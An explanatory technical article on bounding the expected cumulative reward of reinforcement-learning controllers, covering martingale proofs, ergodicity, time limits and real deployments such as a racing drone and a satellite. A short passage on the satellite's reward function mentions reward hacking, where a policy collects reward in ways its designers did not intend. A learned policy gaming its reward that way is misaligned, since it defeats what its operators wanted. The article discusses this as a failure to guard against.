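# Guaranteeing the expected reward of a reinforcement learning policy, in tasks that end and tasks that do not

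## Policies, cumulative reward and what a guarantee asserts

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to control something, such as a pump, a vehicle or the batteries on a power grid. After every action the program receives a number, called the reward, and training adjusts the program to make the total reward as large as possible. Training produces a policy, which is a rule, often a neural network, that picks an action based on the observed state. Nobody can tell from the network's parameters how much reward the policy will collect, so the usual approach is to run it many times and average the results. Where a bad run can damage equipment or injure people, an operator may ask for a guaranteed lower limit on the reward, supported by a proof or at least a statistical argument.

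Such a limit is hard to establish because the same policy, started from the same state, collects different total rewards on different runs. Tasks that run indefinitely add another difficulty, because the best-known proof method for neural policies assumes that the task ends after a finite expected number of steps.

### States, actions and rewards

The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities (the chance of each next state, given the present state and the action) and rewards. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. For example, if a pump works worse after an hour of use, the state has to include how long the pump has been used.

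A small example is a controller that has to empty a tank. The level is 2 (full), 1 (half full) or 0 (empty). Level 0 is a terminal state, meaning the run stops there. Every minute, the controller chooses a low or high pump speed. Water also flows in at an irregular rate, so the level does not always fall. The reward is negative because it represents the electricity the pump uses.

| Action | Chance that the level falls by one | Chance that it stays | Reward for the minute |
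|---|---|---|---|
| Low speed | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| High speed | 0.8 | 0.2 | −2 |

Fixing a policy, such as "high speed at level 2, low speed at level 1", turns the decision process into a Markov chain with rewards, because each state then has only one action, and so one set of transition probabilities and one reward. Under this policy, the system moves from level 2 to level 1 with probability 0.8 at a reward of −2, and from level 1 to level 0 with probability 0.5 at a reward of −1. Training searches among many policies, but a guarantee concerns the chain that one policy produces, and that policy need not be the best one for the guarantee to be valid.

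The cumulative reward R is the sum of the rewards from the start of a run until it ends. It is a random quantity. A run that goes straight from 2 to 1 to 0 has R = −3, and 40% of runs from a full tank do this. A run that stays one extra minute at level 2 and two extra minutes at level 1 has R = −7, with probability 0.02. The expected cumulative reward, E[R], is the average over all the runs that chance could produce. Write v(1) and v(2) for its value from each level. Each value equals the reward for the present minute plus the average value of the state that follows:

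v(1) = −1 + 0.5 · v(1) + 0.5 · 0, so v(1) = −2

v(2) = −2 + 0.2 · v(2) + 0.8 · v(1), so v(2) = −4.5

Running the pump at low speed throughout would give −4 from a full tank, so the example policy is indeed not the best available.

Two equations are enough for the tank because it has only two non-terminal states, but realistic controllers have far more. Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Control Systems using Reward Martingales*, work with states made of real numbers. One of their test problems is CartPole, a standard exercise in which a moving cart has to keep a hinged pole upright. Its state consists of four numbers, and the policy is a network with three layers of 200 units. In their setting, the physical system and the network are both deterministic, and the randomness comes from the sensors. The network computes an action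 from the true state plus random noise, and the action then operates on the true state. The result is again a Markov chain with rewards, but it has infinitely many states, so it can't be solved state by state.

### When a run ends

The termination time T is the number of steps until the system enters a terminal state, or infinity if it never does. For the tank, T is a random number of minutes with an average of 1.25 + 2 = 3.25. If the pump jammed at level 1 and kept drawing power, T would be infinite, and the sum of the rewards would fall without limit.

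Wang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2019), in *Cost Analysis of Nondeterministic Probabilistic Programs*, a forerunner of the work on neural policies, bound the total cost that a randomised computer program runs up before it halts. They distinguish three degrees of termination, which carry over to controllers:

- The system ends with probability 1. Endless runs may be conceivable, but their total probability is zero.
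- The expected termination time E[T] is finite. Zhi and colleagues require this from every initial state and call such a system finitely terminating.
- Long runs are exponentially rare: for large n, the probability that T exceeds n is at most a · exp(−b · n), for some positive constants a and b. The name for this is the concentration property.

Each degree implies the ones above it in the list, but not the ones below it. The tank satisfies all three. The probability that a run lasts more than n minutes is at most 8/3 × 0.5^n, which is about 2.5 in a million for 20 minutes.

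### Supermartingales and submartingales

The proofs in this field rest on a piece of probability theory that is easiest to explain with a gambler. Wu (2015), in *Optional stopping theorem*, considers one who in every round wins a dollar with probability p and loses a dollar otherwise. Let X(n) be the gambler's fortune after n rounds. With p = 1/2 the expected fortune after the next round, given everything that has happened so far, equals the present fortune, and the process X is a martingale. With p below 1/2 the expected next value is at most the present value, and X is a supermartingale. With p above 1/2 it is at least the present value, and X is a submartingale. The names run against intuition, since the supermartingale is the one that tends downwards. (The definitions also require the expected size of X(n) to be finite at every n, which for this gambler is always true.)

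These definitions look one step ahead. The optional stopping theorem carries the inequality over to the moment at which the process stops. That moment must be a stopping time, a random time whose arrival an observer can recognise from the past and present alone. "The first time the tank is empty" qualifies; "the last time the tank is half full before it empties" does not, because recognising it takes knowledge of the future. In the form that Zhi and colleagues use, the theorem reads as follows. Let T be a stopping time with finite expectation, and let there be a constant C such that X never changes by more than C in one step. Then:

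E[X(T)] ≤ E[X(0)] if X is a supermartingale

E[X(T)] ≥ E[X(0)] if X is a submartingale

For a martingale both hold, so the two sides are equal.

Suppose the gambler starts with 3 dollars and stops on reaching either 0 or 10. In a fair game the expected final fortune is 3, so the probability of reaching 10 is 0.3. The condition on T is satisfied, since by Wu's formula the game lasts 3 × 7 = 21 rounds on average. Now let p be 0.4. The fortune is a supermartingale, so its expected final value is at most 3 and the probability of reaching 10 is at most 0.3. The exact probability is about 0.042. Bounds from this theorem are often rather loose, as this one is, because the argument uses only the direction of the drift, not its size.

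The proof shows how the two conditions are used. The lecture notes *Stochastic Processes and Financial Mathematics (part one)* (2024) begin with a capped time, the smaller of T and a fixed number n. A supermartingale stopped at time T is still a supermartingale, because it no longer moves after T. Its expected value at step n is therefore at most its starting value, for every n. The next step is to let n grow until the cap no longer matters. By time T, the process has taken T steps of size at most C, so it has moved by at most C · T, which has a finite average if E[T] is finite. By the dominated convergence theorem, a standard result, the capped expectations then converge to E[X(T)].

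The last step can fail if E[T] is infinite. In the same fair game, a gambler who starts at 0, can borrow without limit and stops when one dollar ahead will stop with probability 1, and every step has size 1. The fortune at stopping is always 1, but the theorem would require an average of 0. The result fails because the expected stopping time is infinite. The classical theorem as Wang and colleagues print it requires only bounded steps, so this gambler is a counterexample to that version. Their own extension, which allows steps that grow with time, does include a condition on stopping, the concentration property.

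If the same gambler must also leave within three rounds, the paradox disappears. The final fortune is +1 with probability 5/8, −1 with probability 2/8 and −3 with probability 1/8, which averages to 0. More generally, the inequality holds for any stopping time capped at a fixed n, with no condition on termination or the size of the steps. An operator who cares only about the first n steps can therefore disregard whether the task ever ends, but the bound leaves out everything after step n.

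In an intermediate case, where the supermartingale never drops below zero, Wu requires only that T be finite with probability 1. This rule does not cover the borrowing gambler, because the debt has no limit.

Reward martingales, the certificates that bound E[R] for neural policies, are an application of the version with finite E[T]. Ranking supermartingales can be used to prove that E[T] is finite.

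### Three claims under one name

The phrase "probabilistic guarantee" can refer to quite different assertions. Here is one of each kind about the tank controller, always starting from a full tank:

- Proved bound on an expectation: the expected cumulative reward is at least −5.
- Proved bound on the probability of a bad run (a tail bound): the probability that a run's cumulative reward is −10 or lower is at most 0.03.
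- Statistical bound: with 95% confidence over the 1,000 recorded runs, the probability that a run's cumulative reward is −10 or lower is at most 0.059.

All three can be true together. The exact expectation is −4.5, and the exact probability of a run at −10 or below is 0.02.

A bound on the expectation only loosely constrains individual runs. A second controller could collect −3 in 98.5% of its runs and −103 in the remaining 1.5%. Its expected cumulative reward would also be −4.5, so it would satisfy the same bound of −5, but an operator whose equipment fails at −100 would hardly consider the two controllers equivalent. If rewards are never positive, Markov's inequality does give a limit for single runs: when the expected loss is at most 5, the probability of losing 10 or more is at most one half, which is far above the true 2%. Conversely, a tail bound of 0.03 at −10 does not limit the expectation,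 because the worst 3% of runs can be arbitrarily bad.

Zhi and colleagues therefore treat the two as separate problems. They first bound E[R] from above and below, then bound the probability that the reward of a single run falls beyond a threshold outside those bounds. Their theorem for the expectation requires a finite E[T], while the one for tails requires the concentration property, which is a stronger condition on the system.

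The statistical bound involves two probabilities that readers easily confuse. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 recorded runs were bad. Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far a sample average strays from the true average, adds a margin of about 0.039 to the observed 0.02. The result, 0.059, is an upper limit on the probability that a future run of the controller is bad. The 95% is the minimum probability that the recorded data produce a limit no lower than the true probability. If many engineers each recorded 1,000 fresh runs and applied the same formula, at most 5% would get a limit below the true probability, and none could tell from the data alone whether they were among that 5%.

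Proved and statistical bounds also rely on different assumptions. A proved bound requires the transition probabilities or, for a neural controller, the system's equations and the distribution of the sensor noise, and it is guaranteed only for the system they describe. Suppose wear has reduced the pump's chance of lowering the level at low speed from 0.5 to 0.3. The expected cumulative reward is now about −5.8, so the bound of "at least −5" is false for the actual tank, even though its proof contains no error. The statistical bound requires no model of the pump, but the recorded runs must be independent and come from the same policy and the same pump that will be in service. Wear that begins after the recording therefore undermines it just as much.

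A plain simulation average belongs to none of the three kinds. To check their proved bounds, Zhi and colleagues simulated 200 runs from each initial state and plotted the mean and standard deviation, which lay within the bounds. This is a sensible test of whether the bounds are tight, but it would be weak evidence about rare events. If a failure occurs once in a thousand runs on average, there is about an 82% chance that 200 runs will not include one.

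## Choosing what to guarantee before deployment

Learned controllers already operate real equipment, and whoever approves one has to decide which measure of its performance needs a guarantee. The choice depends largely on whether the task ends and how serious a failure would be.

### Three controllers on real equipment

In April 2025 a drone steered by a neural network won a race in Abu Dhabi against other autonomous drones, then beat three human champions in a knockout tournament. In *MonoRace*, Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues (2026) describe training the network in simulation to turn the drone's estimated position and motion directly into motor commands. The task ends when the drone finishes two laps through 11 gates or crashes. The fastest completed run took 16.56 seconds.

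In October 2025 a learned controller turned a satellite in orbit for the first time. Djebko, Baumann and colleagues (*LeLaR*, 2025) had trained it in simulation to rotate InnoCube, a 4.2-kilogram satellite, to a commanded orientation and hold it there by changing the speed of three internal wheels. Holding an orientation is a task with no natural end. The unsupervised tests stopped after 15 minutes only because the operators had set that limit for safety and to save power.

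In the same month Yokogawa (2025), a Japanese automation company, announced that several learned agents were controlling the removal of acid gases at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. The company reports that, in the first results, the plant used 10% to 15% less steam and amine, the chemical that absorbs the gases. The plant has to clean gas for as long as gas arrives, so this task does not end either.

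All three teams trained in a simulator, which makes it easy to compute an average reward before deployment. The drone and satellite results give some idea of how far to trust that average. Bahnam and colleagues flew each of their networks 100 times in simulation while varying the drone's physical properties by up to 30%. About 90% of these flights succeeded, and their average lap times were close to the real ones. The simulated crash rates predicted real crashes less well, because the simulator left out the real drone's errors in estimating its position from camera images.

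Sensors also produced errors much larger than ordinary noise. The network that won the time trial crashed in two of its seven real flights, both times because the accelerometer had reached its limit of 16 g and its false readings threw off the position estimate. Seven flights are too few to establish a crash rate, but the cause matters for any guarantee. Zhi and colleagues' bounds allow for sensor error as random noise added to the true state. A saturated accelerometer produces large errors that persist for a while, and the bounds cover them only if the noise model includes such errors.

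Over seven repeated manoeuvres in orbit, the satellite took an average of 66 seconds to settle within one degree of the target, compared with 34 seconds in simulation. The real wheels sometimes failed to respond to commands at low speed, which the simulator did not include. A reward for quick settling would therefore have been lower in orbit than its average in simulation. All seven manoeuvres still reached the required accuracy. The satellite's standard controller reached it in three out of seven, but the engineers had never tuned that controller for high accuracy, and *Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy* (2026), a survey of the field, treats the comparison only as context.

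### When the simulator is exact

An average over simulated runs can be badly wrong even if the simulator is perfect. In *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments*, Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2023) trained a policy on a betting game. The player starts with 100 points and stakes a fraction of the current total on each toss of a fair coin. Heads wins half the stake and tails loses 40% of it. The trained policy's mean final total was 115 over 100 runs of 1,000 tosses each, but about 48,010 over a million runs.

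The first average was too low by a factor of about 400 because a few runs with enormous totals dominate the expectation, and the 100 runs included too few of them. The simulations could just as easily have missed rare, enormous losses. Hoeffding's inequality helps little here because its margin grows with the range of possible results, which is extremely wide in this game.

### Checking one decision at a time

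Most tools for verifying neural networks examine single decisions. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, distinguish step-wise methods, which analyse one evaluation of the policy, from multi-step methods, which follow the policy and its environment over time. Only three of the 17 entries in their July 2026 overview are multi-step.

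A step-wise check takes a set of inputs, such as all sensor readings within a given distance of the true one, and determines whether any of them leads to a forbidden output. In the survey's example, a robot has an obstacle directly ahead, and the check must show that no sensor error within the assumed limits makes the policy choose "forward". The check doesn't require a model of the environment, so engineers can use general-purpose network verifiers. But the problem is NP-hard, and the worst-case computing time of exact methods grows exponentially with network size.

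A per-step check may be the right one for a rule like "never drive into the obstacle in front of you", but it is insufficient where small errors add up. Suppose a verifier has proved that sensor noise can never push a vehicle sideways by more than one centimetre per step. After 100 steps the vehicle may be a metre off course, which is too much if the lane leaves half a metre on each side. Marzari and colleagues point out that a policy can be robust at every step and still become unsafe over a long run.

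Multi-step methods address this by computing which states the system can reach after one step, then after two, and so on. They must add a margin at each step, and these margins accumulate, so the result becomes more pessimistic as the horizon grows. Most methods also assume that the environment's dynamics are known or well approximated. Marzari and colleagues compare step-wise tools on shared problems such as CartPole, but they found no standard benchmarks for multi-step verification. They attribute this to the difficulty of modelling dynamics, uncertainty and requirements that extend over time. Without such benchmarks, deployers will find it hard to compare published multi-step results, and a tool that worked on its developers' example may not work on another system.

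The survey's overview has columns for robustness, safety and the mapping of unsafe regions, but none for reward. Safety alone is not enough, because a drone can avoid crashing by never taking off. A bound on expected cumulative reward also covers performance, and because the reward is summed over the whole run, the bound has to account for accumulated errors.

### What the number leaves out

A bound on reward is useful only if the reward function captures what the designers want. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) lists reward hacking, where a policy collects reward in a way its designers did not intend, among the reasons why reward functions are weak specifications. In their final reward function for the satellite, Djebko and colleagues penalised fast rotation more heavily, and they added a second penalty on abrupt changes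 in the wheel commands as a precaution against reward hacking. Without the second penalty, a proved lower bound on the reward would have been equally valid for a policy that jerked the wheels back and forth.

Some requirements are also awkward to express as a sum. Manganaris and colleagues describe a robot that must keep returning to two offices, must never enter the conference room while it is occupied, and must visit the break room at least once. If the robot earned points for office visits and lost points for interruptions, it could still get a high total by making enough office visits to outweigh a few interruptions. If the rule about the conference room is absolute, the deployer should separately bound the probability of breaking it.

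The expected reward also doesn't show how much runs vary. The controller that averaged −4.5 ended 1.5% of its runs at −103. In the betting game, the 100 runs had a mean of 115 but a median of 0.00025, so the typical player lost almost everything.

### The delivery robot

The length of the run also matters, because the policy with the higher expected reward over a week may have the lower expected reward over a year. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses one point per time step. The direct route takes 10 steps but leads through a crowd, where each trip carries a 1% chance that someone destroys the robot. The safe route takes 20 steps and avoids the crowd.

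A trip earns nothing if the robot is lost, so the direct route has an expected reward of 0.99 × 90 = 89.1 points per trip, against 80 for the safe route. The direct route also takes half as long, so it earns about 8.9 points per time step, against 4 for the safe route. On these figures, the direct route is clearly better.

Now let the robot take the direct route every time. It survives 100 trips with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%. It collects the 90 points for trip number k only if it has survived the first k trips, which has probability 0.99^k. The expected total after n trips is therefore

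90 × (0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99^n) = 8,910 × (1 − 0.99^n)

However long the robot remains in service, this total never exceeds 8,910. The safe route adds 80 points every 20 steps without limit.

| Time steps | Direct route: expected total | Direct route: chance that the robot still exists | Safe route: total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 852 | 90% | 400 |
| 1,000 | 5,649 | 37% | 4,000 |
| 1,900 | 7,590 | 15% | 7,600 |
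| 10,000 | 8,910 | 0.004% | 40,000 |

The safe route's total reward overtakes the direct route's at about 1,900 steps, when about 85% of the robots on the direct route are gone. A deployer who simulated both policies for 1,000 steps would correctly find that the direct route earns more over that period, and would choose it.

If destruction counts as the terminal state, reward martingales would be available for the direct route, which eventually destroys the robot, but not for the safe route. Reward martingales rely on the assumption of finite termination. The direct route satisfies it because the robot lasts 100 trips on average, while the safe route violates it because it never ends.

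Whether the safe route is preferable depends on the price of a new robot, which the reward function omits. Suppose the operator replaces each destroyed robot immediately, at a cost of c points. The direct route then earns an average of (89.1 − 0.01 × c)/10 points per step, which is more than 4 as long as c is below 4,910. A company with many cheap robots might reasonably choose the direct route through the crowd, assuming the robots pose no danger to the crowd. The same policy is a poor choice for long service if there is only one robot and nobody can replace it.

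### Ergodicity

Baumann and colleagues call a reward process ergodic if the average over very many runs at any one moment equals the average over time along a single endless run. On the safe route, both averages are 80 points per trip. On the direct route, the average over many robots is 89.1 points on the first trip and 32.9 on the hundredth, counting destroyed robots as zero. A single robot's average over endless trips is zero, because with probability 1 someone eventually destroys it. The direct route is therefore not ergodic, and its expected reward per trip is a poor guide to what one robot will earn in the long run.

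Any state from which the system cannot recover can cause this, and so can rewards that depend on earlier winnings, as in the betting game. By contrast, Baumann and colleagues expect a controller that regulates the water level in a tank to settle into a stable pattern around the desired level, whatever the starting level. After that, the average over a long record from one tank is the same as the average across many tanks at one moment.

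To cover systems that need time to settle, they also define asymptotic ergodicity, which requires the two averages to agree only in the distant future. The direct route meets this weaker condition because both averages tend to zero as the robots disappear. Ergodicity in this sense means that one long run is representative, but every long run may still end badly. A mixed deployment can fail even the weaker condition. If a robot may be sent to either a small town or a big city and then stays there, an average over both places may not describe either one.

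### Runs that end and runs that someone cuts off

Before asking for a bound, a deployer has to know whether the runs in the test data really ended or only ran out of time. Much of the field trains and tests policies in Gymnasium, which *Gymnasium* (2024) describes as the updated and maintained version of OpenAI Gym, long the de facto standard library of training environments. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* explains that Gym let environments set a time limit so that an agent could not wander in circles forever. Older versions reported the end of a run with the same signal, "done", whether the agent had finished or run out of time.

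Since version 0.26 there have been two signals, which the Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* defines:

- "Terminated" means that the run has reached a terminal state belonging to the task, such as success, failure or a fall. A time limit that is part of the task also counts.
- "Truncated" means that a condition outside the task has stopped the run, for example a limit that only saves computing time. The system could have continued from its last state.

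During training, many algorithms estimate how much reward will follow from each state. After termination this value should be zero, but after truncation the algorithm should use its estimate for the last state. Code that relied on "done" alone often used zero in both cases.

The same confusion can spoil an evaluation. Suppose the pump from the tank example jams at level 1 while running at low speed, and the simulator stops every run after 60 minutes. The logged run has a cumulative reward of about −60, but without the cutoff, it would fall without limit. The average length of the recorded runs is finite because of the same cutoff, so it is not evidence of finite termination.

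Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, had already worked out how the two kinds of limit lead to different policies. In their simplest example, an agent can wait, which earns nothing, or jump, which earns one point. After jumping, it cannot get back and loses a point every step. If the task lasts exactly 10 steps, the best policy is to wait nine times and jump on the tenth, for a total of 1. With one extra step, this policy would total 0, and with two it would total -1, which is worse than never jumping.

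They observed the same effect with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward by moving forward. When the policy knew how much time was left, it learned to throw itself forward at the end, and would have fallen if the simulation had continued. A policy trained in runs of only 200 steps, but with the limit treated as truncation, kept hopping for at least a million steps, or two hours of simulated time.

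A time limit that is part of the task makes a proof easier, as the capped stopping times did for the gambler. The state then has to include the time remaining, because the same position can be worth different amounts early and late in the run. If the limit is only part of the test, a bound up to that point can miss what happens later. In the satellite example, outside disturbances gradually build up momentum in the wheels, and removing it with electromagnets takes more than 2,000 seconds, longer than any of the 15-minute tests. Djebko and colleagues plan longer experiments to try this out.

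### Matching the quantity to the task

Expected cumulative reward would be the wrong quantity to guarantee for the satellite. Its final reward function gives up to 21 points for every second that it rests exactly on target, so a controller that holds the target indefinitely would accumulate reward without limit. Any finite lower bound on that total would be true but nearly useless. A guarantee on the reward per step, or on a discounted sum in which later rewards count for less, would still be meaningful.

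*An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) recommends treating a task as a series of separate runs only if rewards after a reset do not matter. They do matter to an operator who pays for each replacement robot and stays in business after the reset, so the delivery task continues even though each robot's run ends.

| Kind of task | Example | Quantity worth bounding |
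|---|---|---|
| Ends by itself, in success or failure | Drone race, emptying a tank | Expected cumulative reward; also a tail bound if one bad run is costly |
| Ends at a time limit that is part of the task | A robot that works a fixed shift | Expected cumulative reward up to the limit, with the remaining time in the state |
| Runs indefinitely and can recover from any state | Gas plant in normal operation | Average reward per step, or discounted reward if the near future matters more |
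| Runs indefinitely but can fail for good | A single delivery robot in the crowd | Probability of failure over the planned service life, and expected reward over the same period |
| Restarts after a failure, and later rewards still count | A fleet with replacement robots | Average reward per step, including the cost of each restart |
| Stops only because the test stops | Satellite held on target for 15 minutes | The quantity that suits the task without the cut-off |

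## Proving a bound when the task ends

Two equations gave the exact expected reward of the tank controller. A controller whose state consists of real numbers would need infinitely many equations, so Zhi and colleagues replace them with inequalities. Any function that satisfies the inequalities proves a bound, even if it is a rough guess at the true values. They call such functions reward martingales. At the 2024 AAAI conference, they presented them as the first way to verify the cumulative reward of neural controllers under sensor noise.

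### Conditions

The method covers systems that meet five conditions:

- The state space is compact, so every state variable stays within fixed limits.
- The system's equations f and the policy π are Lipschitz continuous, meaning that a change in the input changes the output by at most a fixed multiple. That multiple is the Lipschitz constant, L_f for the system and L_π for the policy.
- The system and the policy are deterministic, apart from the sensor noise.
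- The engineer knows the noise distribution, which either has a limited range or acts independently on each state variable.
- The system is finitely terminating. After reaching a terminal state it stays there and collects no more reward.

Finite termination needs a proof of its own, for which Zhi's group uses ranking supermartingales.

### One inequality per state

Let h be any function that assigns a number to each state. Its pre-expectation at a non-terminal state s is the expected reward for the next step plus the expected value of h after that step:

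pre_h(s) = E[reward for the step + h(next state)]

pre_h(s) equals h(s) at a terminal state. The function h is an upper reward supermartingale if pre_h(s) ≤ h(s) at every non-terminal state, and a lower reward submartingale if pre_h(s) ≥ h(s) at every non-terminal state. Both also require h to lie between two constants, K and K', at every terminal state.

If h is the true expected cumulative reward, pre_h(s) equals h(s) everywhere, which is the kind of equation that solved the tank. The inequalities leave room for error. Here are two guesses for the tank, one for each direction:

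| Level | h, lower guess | pre_h | h, upper guess | pre_h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −5 | −4.76 | −4 | −4.24 |
| 1 | −2.2 | −2.1 | −1.8 | −1.9 |
| 0 (terminal) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For the lower guess, pre_h is at least h at both non-terminal levels, which proves that the expected cumulative reward from a full tank is at least −5. The upper guess proves that it is at most −4. The exact value is −4.5.

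The definition printed by Zhi and colleagues differs from the formula above only in using the reward for the action that the policy would choose without noise. Where the reward depends on the action, the proof requires the average reward over the noisy actions instead. Their computer check still works because it replaces the reward with its largest or smallest possible value.

### From one step to the whole run

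Let s_n be the state after n steps, and let Y_n be h(s_n) plus all rewards collected so far. Y_0 includes no rewards, so Y_0 = h(s_0).

Suppose h is an upper reward supermartingale. Given the history up to step n, the expected value of Y_{n+1} is the reward collected so far plus pre_h(s_n). This is at most the reward collected so far plus h(s_n), which is Y_n, so Y is a supermartingale.

The optional stopping theorem also requires that the steps of Y be bounded and that E[T] be finite. Each step changes Y by the change in h plus one reward. Both are bounded, since h is continuous on a compact state space and the rewards are bounded. E[T] is finite by the assumption of finite termination. The theorem then gives E[Y_T] ≤ h(s_0).

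At the end of the run, Y_T = h(s_T) + R, and h(s_T) is at least K. Subtracting it leaves

E[R] ≤ h(s_0) − K

For a lower reward submartingale, all the inequalities point the other way, and h(s_T) is at most K', so

E[R] ≥ h(s_0) − K'

Both bounds depend only on how h differs between the start and the end, so adding the same constant to h at every state shifts h(s_0), K and K' equally and leaves the bounds unchanged.

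### A task with a constant chance of ending

Consider a machine that earns one point per step and ends its run after each step with probability q. There is one non-terminal state, so a certificate consists of a single number c, with h = 0 at the end. The pre-expectation is

pre_h = 1 + (1 − q) · c

The upper condition, 1 + (1 − q) · c ≤ c, holds exactly when c ≥ 1/q, and the lower condition holds exactly when c ≤ 1/q. Setting c = 1/q satisfies both, so E[R] is exactly 1/q.

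With q = 0.05 the expected reward is 20, so a guess of 25 is a valid upper bound and a guess of 15 is a valid lower bound. The proof still requires q to be positive, because otherwise E[T] would be infinite.

### Where the idea comes from

The inequalities come from the cost analysis of randomised programs by Wang and colleagues. One of their examples is a loop that runs while a number x is at least 1. Each round raises x by 1 with probability 1/4 or lowers it by 1 with probability 3/4. It then sets y to 1 with probability 2/3 or to −1 with probability 1/3, and adds x · y to the total cost.

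The expected total cost from a starting value x is h(x) = (x² + x)/3. We can check this by writing x' for the value after the change. The average of y is 1/3, so the expected cost of the round is x'/3. The expected remaining cost is h(x') = (x'² + x')/3, and the sum of the two is (x'² + 2x')/3. The average of x' is x − 1/2 and the average of x'² is x² − x + 1, so the sum averages to (x² + x)/3, which equals h(x). Starting from 100, the expected total cost is about 3,367.

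A computer can find such functions. The user picks a degree, and the algorithm writes h as a polynomial of that degree with unknown coefficients. It turns the conditions on h into linear constraints, and a standard linear-programming solver finds the coefficients that give the best bound at the chosen starting value.

Earlier methods for this problem could not handle negative costs, which a program incurs whenever it earns something. Wang and colleagues use the example of a Bitcoin miner who pays 1 unit for electricity each round and has a 0.0005 chance of solving a puzzle worth 5,000. In 1% of these successes someone else has solved it too, and the example leaves open who gets paid. If the miner never gets paid in those cases, the expected cost per round is 1 − 0.0005 × 0.99 × 5,000 = −1.475, which is a profit. The program subtracts one unit from the starting balance each round and doesn't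 add the winnings, so a balance of 100 lasts 100 rounds and the expected total cost is −147.5 at worst.

They also prove a version for costs that are never negative, which does not require the task to end. If h is never negative either, the expected cost of the first n steps is at most h(s_0) for any n. Letting n grow extends the bound to the entire run. This works only for upper bounds, and it applies to rewards only if none of them are negative.

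### Training a certificate

A polynomial is often a poor fit for the behaviour of a neural controller. Zhi and colleagues therefore use a second neural network as h, with three layers of 200 units. Linear programming no longer works for this, so they adapt a loop of training and checking. Chatterjee, Henzinger and colleagues (2023), in *A Learner-Verifier Framework for Neural Network Controllers and Certificates of Stochastic Systems*, describe this loop for certificates of safety and of reaching a target. For reward it has four steps:

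1. Cover the state space with a grid so that every state is within a distance τ of some grid state. The distance is the sum of the differences in all coordinates.
2. Train h to satisfy the inequalities at the grid states.
3. Check, with guaranteed limits, whether h satisfies them at all states.
4. If the check fails, add the failing states to the training set as counterexamples, make the grid finer and go back to step 2.

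The loop ends when a certificate passes. If none passes within 60 minutes, the loop stops and the answer is "unknown". A timeout is inconclusive about the controller, because training may have missed a valid certificate.

Training minimises a weighted sum of three penalties. For an upper certificate they are:

- the amount by which h leaves the range from K = −0.01 to K' = 0.01 at terminal grid states;
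- the amount by which the average of h over a sample of possible next states exceeds h(s) − ζ, where ζ is a safety margin;
- the amount by which h at the initial states exceeds a target value.

The third penalty keeps the bound from being too high, since a very large h could satisfy the other two and still be useless. Zhi and colleagues simulate 200 runs and set the target to the best cumulative reward plus 0.1, or to the worst minus 0.1 for a lower certificate.

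Even a training loss of zero would not prove the bound, because the second penalty uses only sampled noise and all three penalties apply only at grid states.

### Bounding the average over the noise

To check the inequalities at a grid state, the verifier needs the expected value of h after the next step. No general formula exists for the average output of a neural network over random inputs, so the verifier computes guaranteed bounds on it. It divides the range of noise values into cells, ten in these experiments. For each cell, it uses interval arithmetic to pass the cell's whole range of noise values through the policy, the system's equations and h, layer by layer, which gives an interval that must contain every possible result.

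The published formula multiplies each interval's upper end by the probability of the largest cell and adds the results. This gives a valid upper limit on the expected value for Chatterjee and colleagues, because their certificates are never negative. Reward martingales can be negative, and the limit can then be too low. For example, if two cells have probabilities 0.4 and 0.6 and h is −10 in both, the expected value is −10, but the formula gives 2 × 0.6 × (−10) = −12 as an upper limit. Using cells of equal probability avoids this problem, because the formula then gives the average of the upper ends, which is a valid upper limit even when they are negative.

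Interval arithmetic overestimates, so the verifier may reject valid certificates. The verifier can be more precise when the policy divides the state space into regions and takes one fixed action in each. It computes the probability that the noisy observation falls into each region, which gives the probability of each action. Since the system is deterministic, each action leads to one next state, so the expected value of h is a finite sum of its values at these states, weighted by their probabilities.

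### The margin between grid states

A check at the grid states has to cover the states in between as well. Moving from a state to the nearest grid state changes h there by at most τ · L_h, where L_h is the Lipschitz constant of h. It also moves the next state by at most τ · L_f · (1 + L_π), which changes h at the next state by at most L_h times as much. The total error is at most

μ = τ · L_h · (1 + L_f · (1 + L_π))

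The verifier therefore checks a stricter condition at each non-terminal grid state. For an upper certificate, the expected value of h after the step must be at most h − ζ, with ζ = r_max + μ. For a lower certificate, it must be at least h − ζ', with ζ' = r_min − μ. r_max and r_min are the largest and smallest rewards possible in a single step.

For example, μ is 0.2 when τ = 0.01, L_h = 5, L_f = 1 and L_π = 2. If the policy earns one point per step, an upper certificate has to fall by 1.2 per step, so its bound will be roughly 20% too high.

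A finer grid reduces μ, but the check still counts the largest (or smallest) possible reward at every state. In the tank, the rewards are −2 at level 2 and −1 at level 1, and a run lasts 3.25 minutes on average. The best upper bound that could pass this check is therefore −1 × 3.25 = −3.25, and the best lower bound is −2 × 3.25 = −6.5. The bound of −5, which a simple guess proved above, cannot pass. This simplification does not weaken the bounds if every step earns the same reward, as in the standard versions of CartPole and MountainCar. For other tasks, the obvious improvement is to use the actual reward at each grid state and add a margin for how much the reward varies nearby.

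If r_max is positive, counting it at every non-terminal state means that an upper certificate h that passes must fall by at least r_max in expectation at each of those states. Since h is bounded, adding a constant makes it non-negative and therefore a ranking supermartingale, which proves the finite termination that the theorem had assumed. If r_min is negative, the same argument works for a lower certificate with its sign reversed.

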